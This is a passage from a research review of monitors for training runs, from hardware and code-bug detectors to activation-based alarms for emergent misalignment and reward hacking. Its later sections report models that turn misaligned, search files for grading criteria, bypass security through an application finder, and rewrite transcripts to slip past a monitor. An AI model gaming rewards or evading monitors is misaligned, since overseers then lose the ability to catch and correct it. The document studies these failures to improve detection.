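For small faults, scaling the gradients provided almost all of the benefit, and detection was essential only when the corruption was severe. Xia and colleagues also tested a version of Altenbernd and colleagues' detector, which reduced the damage from small faults by about a third and added 12% to the running time. Altenbernd and colleagues had reported almost complete recovery with only 1% added running time. The two papers tested different faults, so the detector's performance may depend heavily on the kind of fault.

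### Comparing whole machines

Comparison between machines already works in production. *Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that ByteDance had used for more than a year on training jobs with up to thousands of machines. The company's jobs had two faults a day on average, and engineers took more than half an hour on average to find the faulty machine. Because the machines do similar amounts of work, their readings for processor use, memory and network traffic normally rise and fall together. Minder looks for a machine whose readings differ greatly from the others' for a sustained period.

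Minder reacts in 3.6 seconds on average, and about 90% of its detections are correct. The reported scores imply that it finds about 88% of faults. Because Minder monitors the hardware and not the model, it would probably miss a chip that runs at normal speed but returns wrong numbers.

In Minder, Deng and colleagues fitted a separate model to each measurement because different faults affect different ones. Memory errors, the most common type, showed up in processor use in 80% of cases but in a measure of network congestion in only 9%. A slowdown in the connection between a machine's components always showed up in network congestion and never in processor use. Huang and colleagues' monitors also responded selectively, which suggests that many internal faults would move only a few signals. This is another reason to keep separate charts alongside a joint one.

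### Errors in the training code

Software bugs can also damage a run without visibly changing the metrics developers usually monitor. In 2022, developers trained BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on 384 GPUs. They split its large layers across several GPUs, but each GPU kept its own copy of some small layers that rescale activations. These copies should have stayed identical, but they drifted apart because a bug in the DeepSpeed software library applied gradient clipping, which caps the size of gradients, to these layers on only the first GPU.

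Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, report that the bug caused no abnormal loss or accuracy. The developers found it after 10 days, while investigating another error, and took 12 days to diagnose and fix it. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the mismatched copies raised test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and 4.7% after 4,000.

The tool TrainCheck finds such errors by learning rules that hold during correct training. It records function calls and changes to the model in programs that work properly, then proposes rules from a few templates. For example, a rule may require that two values always match, or that one function always runs before another. If a proposed rule holds in some cases and fails in others, TrainCheck looks for a condition that separates them, and discards the rule if it finds none.

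For BLOOM, the relevant rule is that weights must match across GPUs if the software has marked them as copies and not as parts of a split layer. Without that condition, there were 38 mismatches for every match, so a method that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded this one. TrainCheck learned the rule from a run on two GPUs, which suggests that developers could learn many useful rules with little compute before a large run.

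TrainCheck detected 18 of the 20 real errors that Jiang and colleagues reproduced, each within one training step of the fault's first effect. Detectors that monitored loss, accuracy and gradient norm caught only two, and in both the model had stopped learning altogether. In the reproduction of the BLOOM error, the bug took effect in the second step and TrainCheck raised an alarm in the third. Its reports identified the exact cause of 10 of the 18 detected errors and came close to the cause of the other eight.

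TrainCheck's false-positive rate stayed below 2% when it had learned its rules from five or six programs. Even so, a single bug can set off many alarms. One faulty program broke 100 rules, and 48 of those violations were unrelated to the bug. Many of the 48 concerned a function that this type of model doesn't use, so an engineer who knew the model could dismiss them quickly. On realistic training jobs, checking 100 rules typically added less than 2% to the running time.

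TrainCheck largely avoids the problem of choosing a baseline, because two copies of the same weight should differ by exactly zero at every stage of training. But this works only for checks that have a definite right answer. TrainCheck also can't inspect code such as FlashAttention that is written in lower-level languages, and it records hashes of tensors instead of their values. It would therefore probably miss the rounding errors that Huang and colleagues injected. Their monitors were not designed to find mismatched copies of a weight.

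### Broken runs and bad dispositions

All these monitors check for errors in the computation. A run without such errors can still produce a model that tends to behave harmfully or dishonestly. For example, if developers finetune a model on subtly harmful medical advice, the model can learn to give that advice while every chip returns the right numbers, every copy of the weights matches and the loss falls smoothly. TrainCheck would find no broken rules, because the code runs as written.

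Numerical monitors would still help engineers interpret an alarm about the model's character. If a reading for honesty shifts while the hardware and software checks show no fault, the training data and objective become more likely causes. Detecting the shift requires separate signals that track the model's dispositions.

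## Signals of misalignment along chosen trait directions

Researchers can test a monitor on a known fault by finetuning a model on bad examples to give it a bad disposition, much as engineers flip a bit to test hardware. The usual test case is emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from a narrow set of examples to unrelated subjects.

### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) describes finetuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw without warning about it. The finetuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to coding, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The more capable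 GPT-4.1, once finetuned, gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

When the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching, training on the same answers produced no similar misalignment, so flawed code alone isn't enough to cause it. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the examples, which fits the "misaligned persona" features that OpenAI researchers describe in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

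Models differ greatly in how readily they become misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, finetuned 12 open models on insecure code with two random seeds each. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became clearly misaligned with both seeds. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports no clear relation between model size and misalignment across eight open models and 13 datasets. The choice of harmful training data may explain part of the disagreement, because harmful advice can affect small models that insecure code barely changes. In one pair of runs by Nghiem and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a misalignment rate of 29% after training on bad professional advice but only 4% after training on insecure code.

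### Seven readings from each checkpoint

The monitor in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and confidence.

To find the direction for a trait, Nghiem and colleagues wrote five instructions that express it and five that contradict it. For harmlessness, one instruction told the model to refuse requests that could cause harm, and another told it to help regardless of harm. They combined each instruction with 30 questions and recorded the activations at one layer, at the last token of the prompt. This gave 150 sets of activations for the trait and 150 against it. The trait direction is the difference between the averages of these two groups, scaled to length 1. All seven directions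 come from the starting model and stay fixed during training.

Every ten training steps, the researchers ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations at the same layer. Then, for each trait,

drift = (reading now − reading at the start) / length of the average starting activation

where a reading is the average activation's position along the trait direction. If the starting activation has length 100 and the honesty reading falls from 12 to 7, the drift is −0.05. Dividing by the length matters because starting activations in the four models differ in length by a factor of about 80. The seven drift values together form the checkpoint's drift vector.

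A drift vector doesn't show by itself whether a checkpoint is dangerous, so the researchers trained a regressor to predict this from examples. They finetuned each of four open models on four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, ordinary maths problems, and a mostly harmless mixture with some harmful requests and compliant answers. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. At each checkpoint, the model answered 72 open-ended questions and GPT-4o graded the answers. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of the gradable answers were misaligned. For each model, the researchers trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict the misalignment rate from the seven drift values. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

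The labels are coarse enough that one answer can change a checkpoint from safe to dangerous. If all 72 answers are gradable, four misaligned answers give a rate of 5.6%, which is labeled safe, and five give 6.9%, which is labeled dangerous. Near the threshold, chance typically moves the measured rate by about three percentage points. However, when Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced the original judge and regraded the final answers from the 36 test runs, every run stayed on the same side of the threshold.

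### How much the monitor caught

Nghiem and colleagues tested the monitor on three datasets that the regressor hadn't seen: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. With four models and three seeds, this gave 36 runs and 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed 4 of the dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised an alarm on 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%).

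These rates look better than they would on an ordinary training run, where dangerous checkpoints are far rarer. The test is also narrower than the count of 468 checkpoints suggests. Training on the number sequences never took any model over the threshold, so every dangerous checkpoint came from training on bad advice, and the calibration data already included bad medical advice.

Across the final checkpoints of the 48 calibration runs, one principal component accounted for 78.6% of the variance in the drift vectors. Movement along this component mainly combines lower harmlessness and helpfulness with higher power-seeking. Part of the 78.6% comes from overlap between the trait directions, because directions such as harmlessness and honesty inevitably resemble each other. Removing the overlap lowers the figure to 56.9%. For random drifts of the same size, measured along the same seven directions,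 the 95th percentile was 54.5%. The shared pattern is real, but measuring almost any data along these seven directions would have produced a fairly dominant axis.

Position along that axis is not enough for a good alarm. Two Llama runs ended at nearly the same point on it, one with a misalignment rate of 4% and the other with 29%, and only the full set of seven values distinguished them. The table compares the seven-trait monitor with regressors that used other signals:

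| Signals given to the regressor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the weight update in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Seven principal components of raw activations | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Main axis of trait drift only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
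| 256 sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Training loss missed nearly half of the dangerous checkpoints, although it carries some information within a single run. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, finetuned models on several narrow datasets and found that misalignment usually rose as training loss fell. The loss measures how well the model has learned the data, so it tracks misalignment if the data are bad. But loss also falls when a model learns harmless maths, and the monitor has to distinguish the two cases.

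Swapping the seven alignment traits for seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 36.9%. With seven random directions, the miss rate was 43.9%. Detection therefore depends heavily on which directions are measured, which supports charting a few named signals before raw activations.

The advantage over principal components is less secure. The table shows each alternative with the regressor that suited it best, which for principal components was a linear one. With a linear regressor, the seven traits missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones, worse overall than the principal components. With a random forest, the principal components missed 58.5% of dangerous checkpoints, probably because the forest fitted quirks of the calibration runs. So the trait directions were better only with a flexible regressor. The autoencoder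 comparison is also weak, because each autoencoder took only a few seconds to train on a small sample of activations, and larger ones may do better.

The evidence for joint monitoring is also weaker than the use of seven signals suggests. Nghiem and colleagues removed traits one at a time, using only the calibration data to choose which. A monitor with only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility made the same decisions as the full set, and honesty alone missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints, though they don't give its false-alarm rate. But a poorly chosen set of harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness missed 63 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, including every one from Llama. The traits that mattered most also differed between models, so a developer couldn't safely reuse a short list chosen for another model.

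The weight signal in the table measures only the size of an update, but its direction may also be useful. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* reports preliminary evidence that emergent misalignment can be detected by measuring how similar a finetuning update is to an "evil" direction in the weights. An engineer could compute this similarity without running any prompts.

### Harmless training also moves the model

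A monitor could score well in these tests just by detecting that finetuning had changed the model a lot. To check this, Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of first-person stories that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each of the same prompts. They then finetuned every model on each version, three times over, with the same 1,000 prompts in both members of a pair. The table gives the approximate size of the drift vector and the misalignment rate at the end of training:

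| Model | Drift, reckless stories | Drift, safe stories | Misaligned, reckless | Misaligned, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.23 | 0.08 | 26.4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.41 | 22.2% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.28 | 0.18 | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.12 | 21.7% | 0% |

Harmless training moved Llama 72% as far as harmful training did, yet its answers stayed aligned. The monitor, used without retraining, accounted for the direction of movement as well as the distance. It predicted only about a fifth as much misalignment for Llama's harmless runs as for its harmful ones. Across all 312 checkpoints, it missed 6 of 96 dangerous ones and flagged 2 of 216 safe ones. Four of the six misses came from Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints, all close to the threshold.

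This is the study's best evidence that the signals respond to harmful content and not just to finetuning. The prompts were identical, so only the completions could have caused the difference.

Longer harmless training caused more false alarms. When the researchers finetuned the models for 626 steps on Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers, misalignment stayed below 6%, but an alarm based only on the main drift axis went off at about 69% of checkpoints. They then added an example of long harmless training to the calibration data and gave the detector the training step as well as the position on the axis, so that the alarm depended on the stage of the run, as limits do in a batch plant. The new detector raised no false alarms on three of the models and flagged 2.8% of checkpoints on the fourth. It also caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial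 advice.

This detector's accuracy was sensitive to its alarm threshold, though. It raises an alarm when its estimated probability of danger exceeds 50%. With a 60% threshold, it would have missed 26% of dangerous checkpoints on Llama, and with a 40% threshold, it would have flagged 25% of safe ones on Qwen.

### No control chart was part of the test

The regressor was trained on both dangerous and healthy checkpoints, whereas a control chart uses only healthy ones, so the regressor's low error rates don't show that a T² chart of the same seven signals would work. The principal component result doesn't show this either, because those components were also fed to a regressor trained on dangerous examples. Nobody computed T² or Q against a healthy baseline, so the 18.0% miss rate also isn't evidence against the industrial method.

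A further experiment showed how much the monitor depended on dangerous examples in its calibration data. Nghiem and colleagues removed all three harmful-advice datasets from that data and tested the monitor on them. It still missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the extreme sports stories, it missed 68%. The calibration data for Qwen and Gemma then contained no dangerous checkpoints, and the monitor missed every dangerous test checkpoint from both models. A random forest predicts averages of the rates in its calibration data, so it cannot predict a rate above 6% if none of those rates exceeds 6%.

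A T² chart doesn't have this weakness, because a large enough departure from the baseline raises an alarm even if nobody has seen that kind of fault before. But as with Q, unfamiliar but harmless training could also set it off. In the matched runs, each model's three safe runs ended at similar distances, well short of the reckless ones. A chart might therefore have separated the safe runs from the reckless ones if its baseline included safe sports stories, but might have flagged both if its baseline came only from maths problems.

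The study has too little data from healthy runs to settle the matter. Only one dataset in its calibration set, the maths problems, was meant to be harmless. That dataset provides three runs and 39 checkpoints per model, and successive checkpoints resemble each other. Even in this baseline, nine of Mistral's 39 checkpoints crossed the danger threshold.

Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026) tested the chart more directly, on a different kind of fault, in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*. They looked for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger with a particular input pattern. They repeatedly trained and updated classifiers on clean data and measured how much the distribution of values in each layer changed with each update. They computed the mean and covariance matrix of these changes, then scored each new update by its squared Mahalanobis distance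 from the clean ones, which is equivalent to T². Across four datasets and eight kinds of attack, the average detection accuracy was 95% after one update, and 89% when the model had first gone through several harmless updates. This shows that a T² chart with a baseline built only from clean updates can detect deliberate tampering in small networks that take little compute to retrain.

The same distance has performed worse with language models when the baseline was too narrow. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) describes a detector that applies it to single inputs instead of checkpoints. On harmless but unfamiliar data, the false-alarm rate was 98.4%. Adding 20 harmless Swahili samples to the baseline reduced the rate to 7.6%, with little loss of sensitivity to misalignment. For a training monitor, this suggests collecting a few harmless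 runs on many kinds of data before repeating any one kind many times. Even the best detectors in that benchmark detected very few cases of insecure code.

### When the alarm came

The trait monitor's first alarm came before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in 4 of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in 4. Checkpoints were ten training steps apart. On average, the alarm came 0.4 steps before the crossing, with a range from 20 steps early to 10 steps late.

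All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, and none in the 12 runs that stayed safe, so they were early warnings that the scoring counted as errors. The four missed checkpoints correspond to the four late alarms, which means that the monitor caught every dangerous run, at most one checkpoint late. The misalignment rate is noisy near 6%, so a difference of one checkpoint in either direction means little.

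The design should produce a lead close to zero. The regressor learned to predict the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint, so a perfect one would cross the threshold exactly when behaviour did. Testing whether the activations contain an earlier warning would require training a regressor to predict the rate several checkpoints later. One reason to try is that the internal readings of Kaplan's finetuned models shifted at doses of harmful data too small to change the models' answers.

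At present, the monitor's main benefit is that each reading takes only one pass over 115 prompts, without generating text or using a judge. A developer could take readings often and run the behavioural test only after an alarm, but calibrating the monitor for one model first took 12 finetuning runs and about 11,000 graded answers.

An alarm that coincides with the change in behaviour can still come early enough to save most of a finetuning run. In seven runs where misalignment appeared, Schreiber and Goldstein found that the last safe checkpoint had already acquired 93% of the intended skill on average, so reverting to it would lose little of that skill. Betley and colleagues are more doubtful about stopping early. In their runs on a 32-billion-parameter coding model, coding performance kept improving after misalignment became distinguishable at about 40 steps.

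Changes in behaviour may also give early warning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on clean, mildly bad and strongly bad versions of medical and maths data, saving a checkpoint every two steps. An AI judge scored each checkpoint from 0 to 100 for hallucination (making up facts) and for malice. With bad medical data, they report that hallucination rose 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious behaviour. With clean data, both scores stayed near zero.

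That would be a far longer warning than the trait monitor gave, but the size of the lead is uncertain. At two steps per checkpoint, 18 to 22 checkpoints are 36 to 44 steps. Yet Park and colleagues also report that hallucination rose from step 2 and malice began at steps 14 to 16, a gap of only six or seven checkpoints. The longer figure must depend on a different definition of when each behaviour emerged.

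Hallucination was also a poor predictor of what followed. With bad maths data, its score climbed above 60 while malice stayed close to zero. A model that trains on false medical statements or wrong sums is learning to make things up, so the early rise may only show that it has begun to learn the bad data. The rise would still justify an alarm, because someone could inspect the data before anything worse developed. But both scores come from graded answers, so the study doesn't show whether an internal signal for hallucination would rise as early. None of the seven trait directions measures hallucination directly. The closest is honesty, but a model can give wrong answers without being dishonest.

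### Using the monitor on a different run

A developer would want to calibrate a monitor once and reuse it. Nghiem and colleagues tested this under several changes, with very different results:

| What changed | Dangerous checkpoints missed | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning instead of LoRA | 21.5% to 21.7% | 8.9% with a lower threshold |
| New model, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0% | Not needed |
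| New model, Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters) | 100% | 16.4% after recalibration |
| Starting model already misaligned | 100% | No good setting at the 6% threshold |

Full finetuning adjusts all of a model's weights, so it resembles frontier training more closely than LoRA does. The drift pointed in nearly the same direction as before, but it reached its full size within 10 steps instead of about 60. The monitor still ranked checkpoints by danger fairly well, but its predicted rates were too low. A lower threshold fixed much of this, although the researchers chose it using the test labels, which a developer wouldn't have.

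In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found a direction in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that causes broad misbehaviour when transplanted into a related model. Whether finetuning on harmful data uses that direction depends on the finetuning method. A monitor that relies on a single direction could therefore catch a fault under LoRA and miss the same fault under full finetuning.

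Transfer to new models can be hard to predict. A random forest trained on the four smaller models worked on one of the two larger models, Phi-4, but missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints on the other, Qwen 14B, even though one of the smaller models was also a Qwen. A linear regressor missed 34.5% of them. The developer of a new frontier model couldn't know in advance whether a detector would work on it, and would have to make misaligned copies of the model to find out.

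The limits are also specific to the exact wording of the instructions that defined the traits. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased all 70 instructions, the monitor ranked checkpoints almost as well as before, but its miss rate at the same threshold rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Engineers would need to recalibrate the limits after even a careful rewrite.

The monitor failed most seriously on runs that started from an already misaligned model, where it never raised an alarm. After recalibration on similar runs, it caught every dangerous checkpoint at the 6% threshold but also flagged every safe one. A likely reason is that drift measures change since the start of the run, and a model that starts out misaligned doesn't need to change much. This is the same Phase I problem of a faulty baseline. A developer would have to test the starting checkpoint thoroughly by other means before using a monitor of this kind.

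Repeated changes of direction may be just as difficult. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments that moved models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. The models' internal drift rose and fell throughout training whether their behaviour was getting better or worse, and the results were sensitive to superficial properties of the data. Nghiem and colleagues tested only runs that used a single kind of data, where drift mostly builds up in one direction. A frontier model's post-training mixes good and bad influences and may partly undo earlier changes, so its drift could look more like the rise and fall in *An Emergent Mirage*.

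The regressor's training target is also a simplification. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* separates misalignment into eight behaviours and reports that models with similar overall rates can have very different profiles, and that a low overall rate can hide a large shift in one behaviour. A monitor trained on the overall rate would learn to classify such a checkpoint as safe. Nghiem and colleagues partly address this with a separate test of 140 prompts covering all seven traits, which agreed with the monitor at 96.4% of checkpoints. However, that test also gives a single average, so it could miss a sharp decline in one trait.

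## Learned features and probes, from finetuning to reinforcement learning

The seven-trait monitor can detect a fault only if it moves the model along one of the seven directions. A sparse autoencoder learns far more directions, without anyone having to choose them in advance. An engineer who compared millions of its features before and after training might therefore find a change nobody had thought to look for.

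### Comparing a model with its earlier self

OpenAI's researchers made this comparison on GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activations of a middle layer. They also finetuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. The comparison had four steps:

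1. Give the original and the finetuned copies the same 44 prompts, which tend to draw out misaligned answers, and average each feature's activation.
2. Rank the features by how much their average rose after finetuning, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the model with each of these features, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. A feature that matters should make the original model misbehave when added, and make a misaligned copy behave better when subtracted.
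4. Interpret the features that pass, mainly by reading the texts that activate them most.

The researchers ended up with ten features. The one with the strongest effect on behaviour, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, had only the tenth-largest rise. It responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by asking it to play a role. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that finetuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, which would explain why the misbehaviour spreads beyond bad advice.

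The toxic persona feature alone separated all the misaligned copies from the aligned ones. The researchers had picked the feature partly because it rose in many of the same copies, so this result is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Two further experiments are more informative.

In one experiment, the training set stayed at 6,000 examples while the share of bad answers varied. The misalignment evaluation began to detect misalignment at 25% bad answers for health advice and 75% for code. At 5% bad answers, the evaluation still scored 0% for both, but the toxic persona feature's activation had already risen substantially. In the other experiment, a model trained to cheat on real coding problems also scored 0% on the misalignment evaluation, but the feature was more active than before training. Separate tests found that this model had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage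 oversight, so an alarm on the feature would have been correct.

These results compare finished runs with different amounts of bad data. They show that the feature is more sensitive than the evaluation, but not that it rises earlier within a single run. A developer would need to track the feature across checkpoints to find that out.

In small open models, too, bad training data can change activations while hardly changing answers. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters were finetuned on medical advice. When 5% of the advice was bad, their activations were 28% as far from those of a cleanly trained copy as when all of it was bad. At 10%, they were 45% as far. Graded answers to open-ended questions hardly changed until all the advice was bad, and even questions refined to expose the problem did so only when about 50% was bad. Kaplan's results on Qwen fit the same pattern. But distance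 alone doesn't distinguish the effect of bad advice from the ordinary difference between two finetuning runs. A second clean copy would show how much of the 28% comes from that ordinary difference.

Early detection would be useful, partly because this kind of fault was easy to repair. About 35 steps of further finetuning on secure code reduced the misalignment score of a GPT-4o copy trained on insecure code to 0.1%. Finetuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well. On a wider set of tests, though, some of the bad behaviour was still above its original level after 180 steps.

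### Finding a change nobody named

Both the evaluation prompts and the steering test depended on OpenAI's researchers knowing what fault they were looking for. To see how much this mattered, they repeated the first two steps, comparing features on the finetuning data instead of the evaluation prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100 of 2.1 million. Someone reading through those 100 would have had a fair chance of noticing a problem. But the steering step measures a feature's effect on a known behaviour, so it isn't clear how an engineer would work out which of the 100 mattered.

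The researchers acknowledge that their case was easy. A grader could easily recognise the misbehaviour, it appeared without much sampling, and the finetuning was brief and narrow, so a bad persona was likely to be among the largest changes. Full post-training changes a model in many more ways, and may change the activations so much that an autoencoder trained beforehand no longer describes them well. The researchers suggest that longer training may require crosscoders, which learn a shared set of features for several models.

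Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They examined the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most. Most were unrelated to alignment and responded to things like particular tokens or the layout of a conversation. The researchers read descriptions of the rest to pick about 30 candidates per model, and a fifth of these caused misalignment when steered. Features picked at random from the same lists almost never caused it.

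The size of a feature's shift did not predict whether the feature affected misalignment. This is a problem for an automatic alarm, which would most naturally respond to the largest shifts. In both studies, people did much of the detecting by reading the features.

Vetter and colleagues improved one part of the method. They compared each misaligned copy with a copy finetuned on good advice in the same subject, whereas OpenAI had used the original model for comparison. Finetuning on medical advice, for example, changes many features whether the advice is good or bad, and comparing the two finetuned copies largely cancels out those changes. When engineers train two copies to test a new dataset, the comparison copy should therefore learn from trusted data in the same field.

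Charting every feature separately would be impractical because, with limits at three standard deviations, 2.1 million well-behaved charts would give about 5,700 false alarms at every checkpoint. Feature comparison seems better suited to investigating an alarm from another signal, or to a review between training stages, when people have time to read a list of 100 features.

A joint chart could still include a few features that have passed a steering test, each as a named signal, and these might help with diagnosis. In OpenAI's experiments, finetuning on obviously bad advice tended to raise a feature for sarcasm in fiction, while subtly bad advice raised one for understatement. Insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern. An engineer who saw one of these patterns would have some idea which data to inspect first, although part of the analysis used only one finetuned copy per dataset.

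### Readings from the model's own episodes

Reinforcement learning needs monitoring as well, since it can also produce emergent misalignment. When OpenAI's researchers trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded bad advice, it became misaligned in unrelated areas too. All the comparisons so far use fixed text, but a model can't cheat on a task when it is only given a fixed set of neutral questions. To catch reward hacking, engineers have to take readings from episodes, the model's own attempts at its training tasks, which change throughout the run.

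Suppose a feature related to cheating averages 0.5 on coding tasks and 0.1 on everything else. If a tenth of the episodes are coding tasks, the overall average is 0.14. If the developer raises the share of coding tasks to 30%, the average increases to 0.22, although the model hasn't changed. Engineers can correct for this by averaging the feature within each type of task and then combining the averages in fixed proportions.

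Even on a single task, the reading can rise for two reasons. The new weights may respond differently to the same text, or the model may have started writing different text. For instance, a model that learns to run tests before it answers will produce more text about tests, which may activate a feature for gaming them. Engineers could separate the two by controlling which model reads which text:

| Text | Model whose activations engineers record | Source of any change |
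|---|---|---|
| Saved episodes | Each new checkpoint | Weights |
| New episodes on a fixed set of tasks | One early checkpoint | What the model now writes |
| New episodes on the current tasks | Each new checkpoint | Weights, writing and tasks together |

Saved episodes give the cleanest comparison, but they contain none of the tricks the model has learned since. An early checkpoint can process text that contains the new tricks, but it may not identify them as tricks. Taking both readings would require one extra pass over each text and no new generation.

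Episode length also matters if the monitor uses a feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. If 1% of ordinary episodes exceed a limit and episodes then become ten times as long, nearly 10% will exceed it with no change in how the model behaves, assuming each stretch of text has the same independent chance of crossing the limit. Limits therefore have to account for episode length as well as task type.

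### Anthropic's feature pipeline

Anthropic monitored learned features during the reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (*System Card*, 2026). The pipeline started from a list of concepts that included reward hacking, deception, unsafe behaviour, awareness of being tested, and distress. An automated process wrote contrasting pairs of texts for each concept and used them to find the matching features in a sparse autoencoder. Researchers then added features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.

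At intervals during post-training, the pipeline sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in every transcript. It flagged a transcript if this value fell in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and discarded those in which the feature had an innocent explanation, such as a character in a story talking about deception. The pipeline then filtered the remaining clusters for worrying behaviour, and people reviewed the worst.

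Anthropic gives three examples of what this turned up:

- A "strategic manipulation" feature activated while the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored. It eventually found the grading criteria.
- Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security activated when the model, which had been given a web browser, opened an application finder and used it to run commands directly.
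- A feature for guilt over wrongdoing activated when the model emptied some files that it had no tool to delete.

The third case was the developers' mistake. The task required deleting files, but a bug had left out the deletion tool, and emptying the files was a valid solution. Anthropic was still concerned, because rewarding something that the model internally represents as wrong might encourage other misbehaviour. For a process engineer, this is the most encouraging of the three examples, because the alarm led to a specific defect that someone could fix. The company says that it sometimes corrected training problems the pipeline had found. It never used the activations as a direct training signal. This precaution matters because training through a probe's score can badly degrade the probe, as Fel, Kowal and colleagues found in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*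 (2026).

Most of the pipeline's concepts came from a list written beforehand, so it does not test whether a monitor can notice a change that nobody named in advance. It also filters individual episodes. A top-1% rule always flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature, so with 50 independent features, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would be flagged at least once. The clustering step has to remove nearly all of these transcripts.

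Engineers could turn the filter into a control chart by tracking how many transcripts it flags. If they sampled 10,000 independent transcripts at each checkpoint, one feature should flag about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of about 10. A count above 130 would raise an alarm. This would detect a small general shift that no single transcript revealed, but a different mix of tasks could also change the count, so engineers would have to recalculate the expected count whenever the mix changed.

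Anthropic presents the flagged episodes as case studies. These show that the pipeline can find real problems, but not how many it missed or how much reviewers had to read for each one found.

### A separate monitor that reads transcripts

Anthropic does have figures for a different monitor, which judges the content of training transcripts. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a test of one of the monitor's main components on material known to be bad. The component reliably detected all the datasets that earlier research had used to produce emergent misalignment. It also detected about 90% of the reward hacks in the test often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe issue if they had appeared in training. The 90% is a share of the kinds of hack tested, so the monitor may still miss many individual episodes of a hack counted as detected.

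Most of the cheating the monitor missed looked like ordinary poor work. The monitor didn't reliably flag models that completed only the graded part of a task or stated a wrong answer confidently enough to convince the grader. It classed one failed attempt to misuse a tool as inefficiency. It missed another hack because the training prompt had described that behaviour as permissible.

Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite detected transcripts to make the monitor less likely to catch them. After a single attempt, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of the hacks below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically hard because it doesn't train the model against this monitor.

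A feature monitor might catch some of the hacks that the transcript monitor misses. If a model answers only the graded part of a task, the transcript just looks incomplete, but a feature for gaming the score might still be active. Running both monitors on the same known hacks would show whether they miss the same ones, and would also measure the feature pipeline's recall, which is currently unknown.

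Developers can also detect a problem without understanding it. Before Anthropic first deployed Mythos Preview internally, its training monitors detected reward hacking loosely similar to the reckless actions the model later took in real use. Anthropic acknowledges that it wasn't clear at the time how the behaviour would carry over beyond training.

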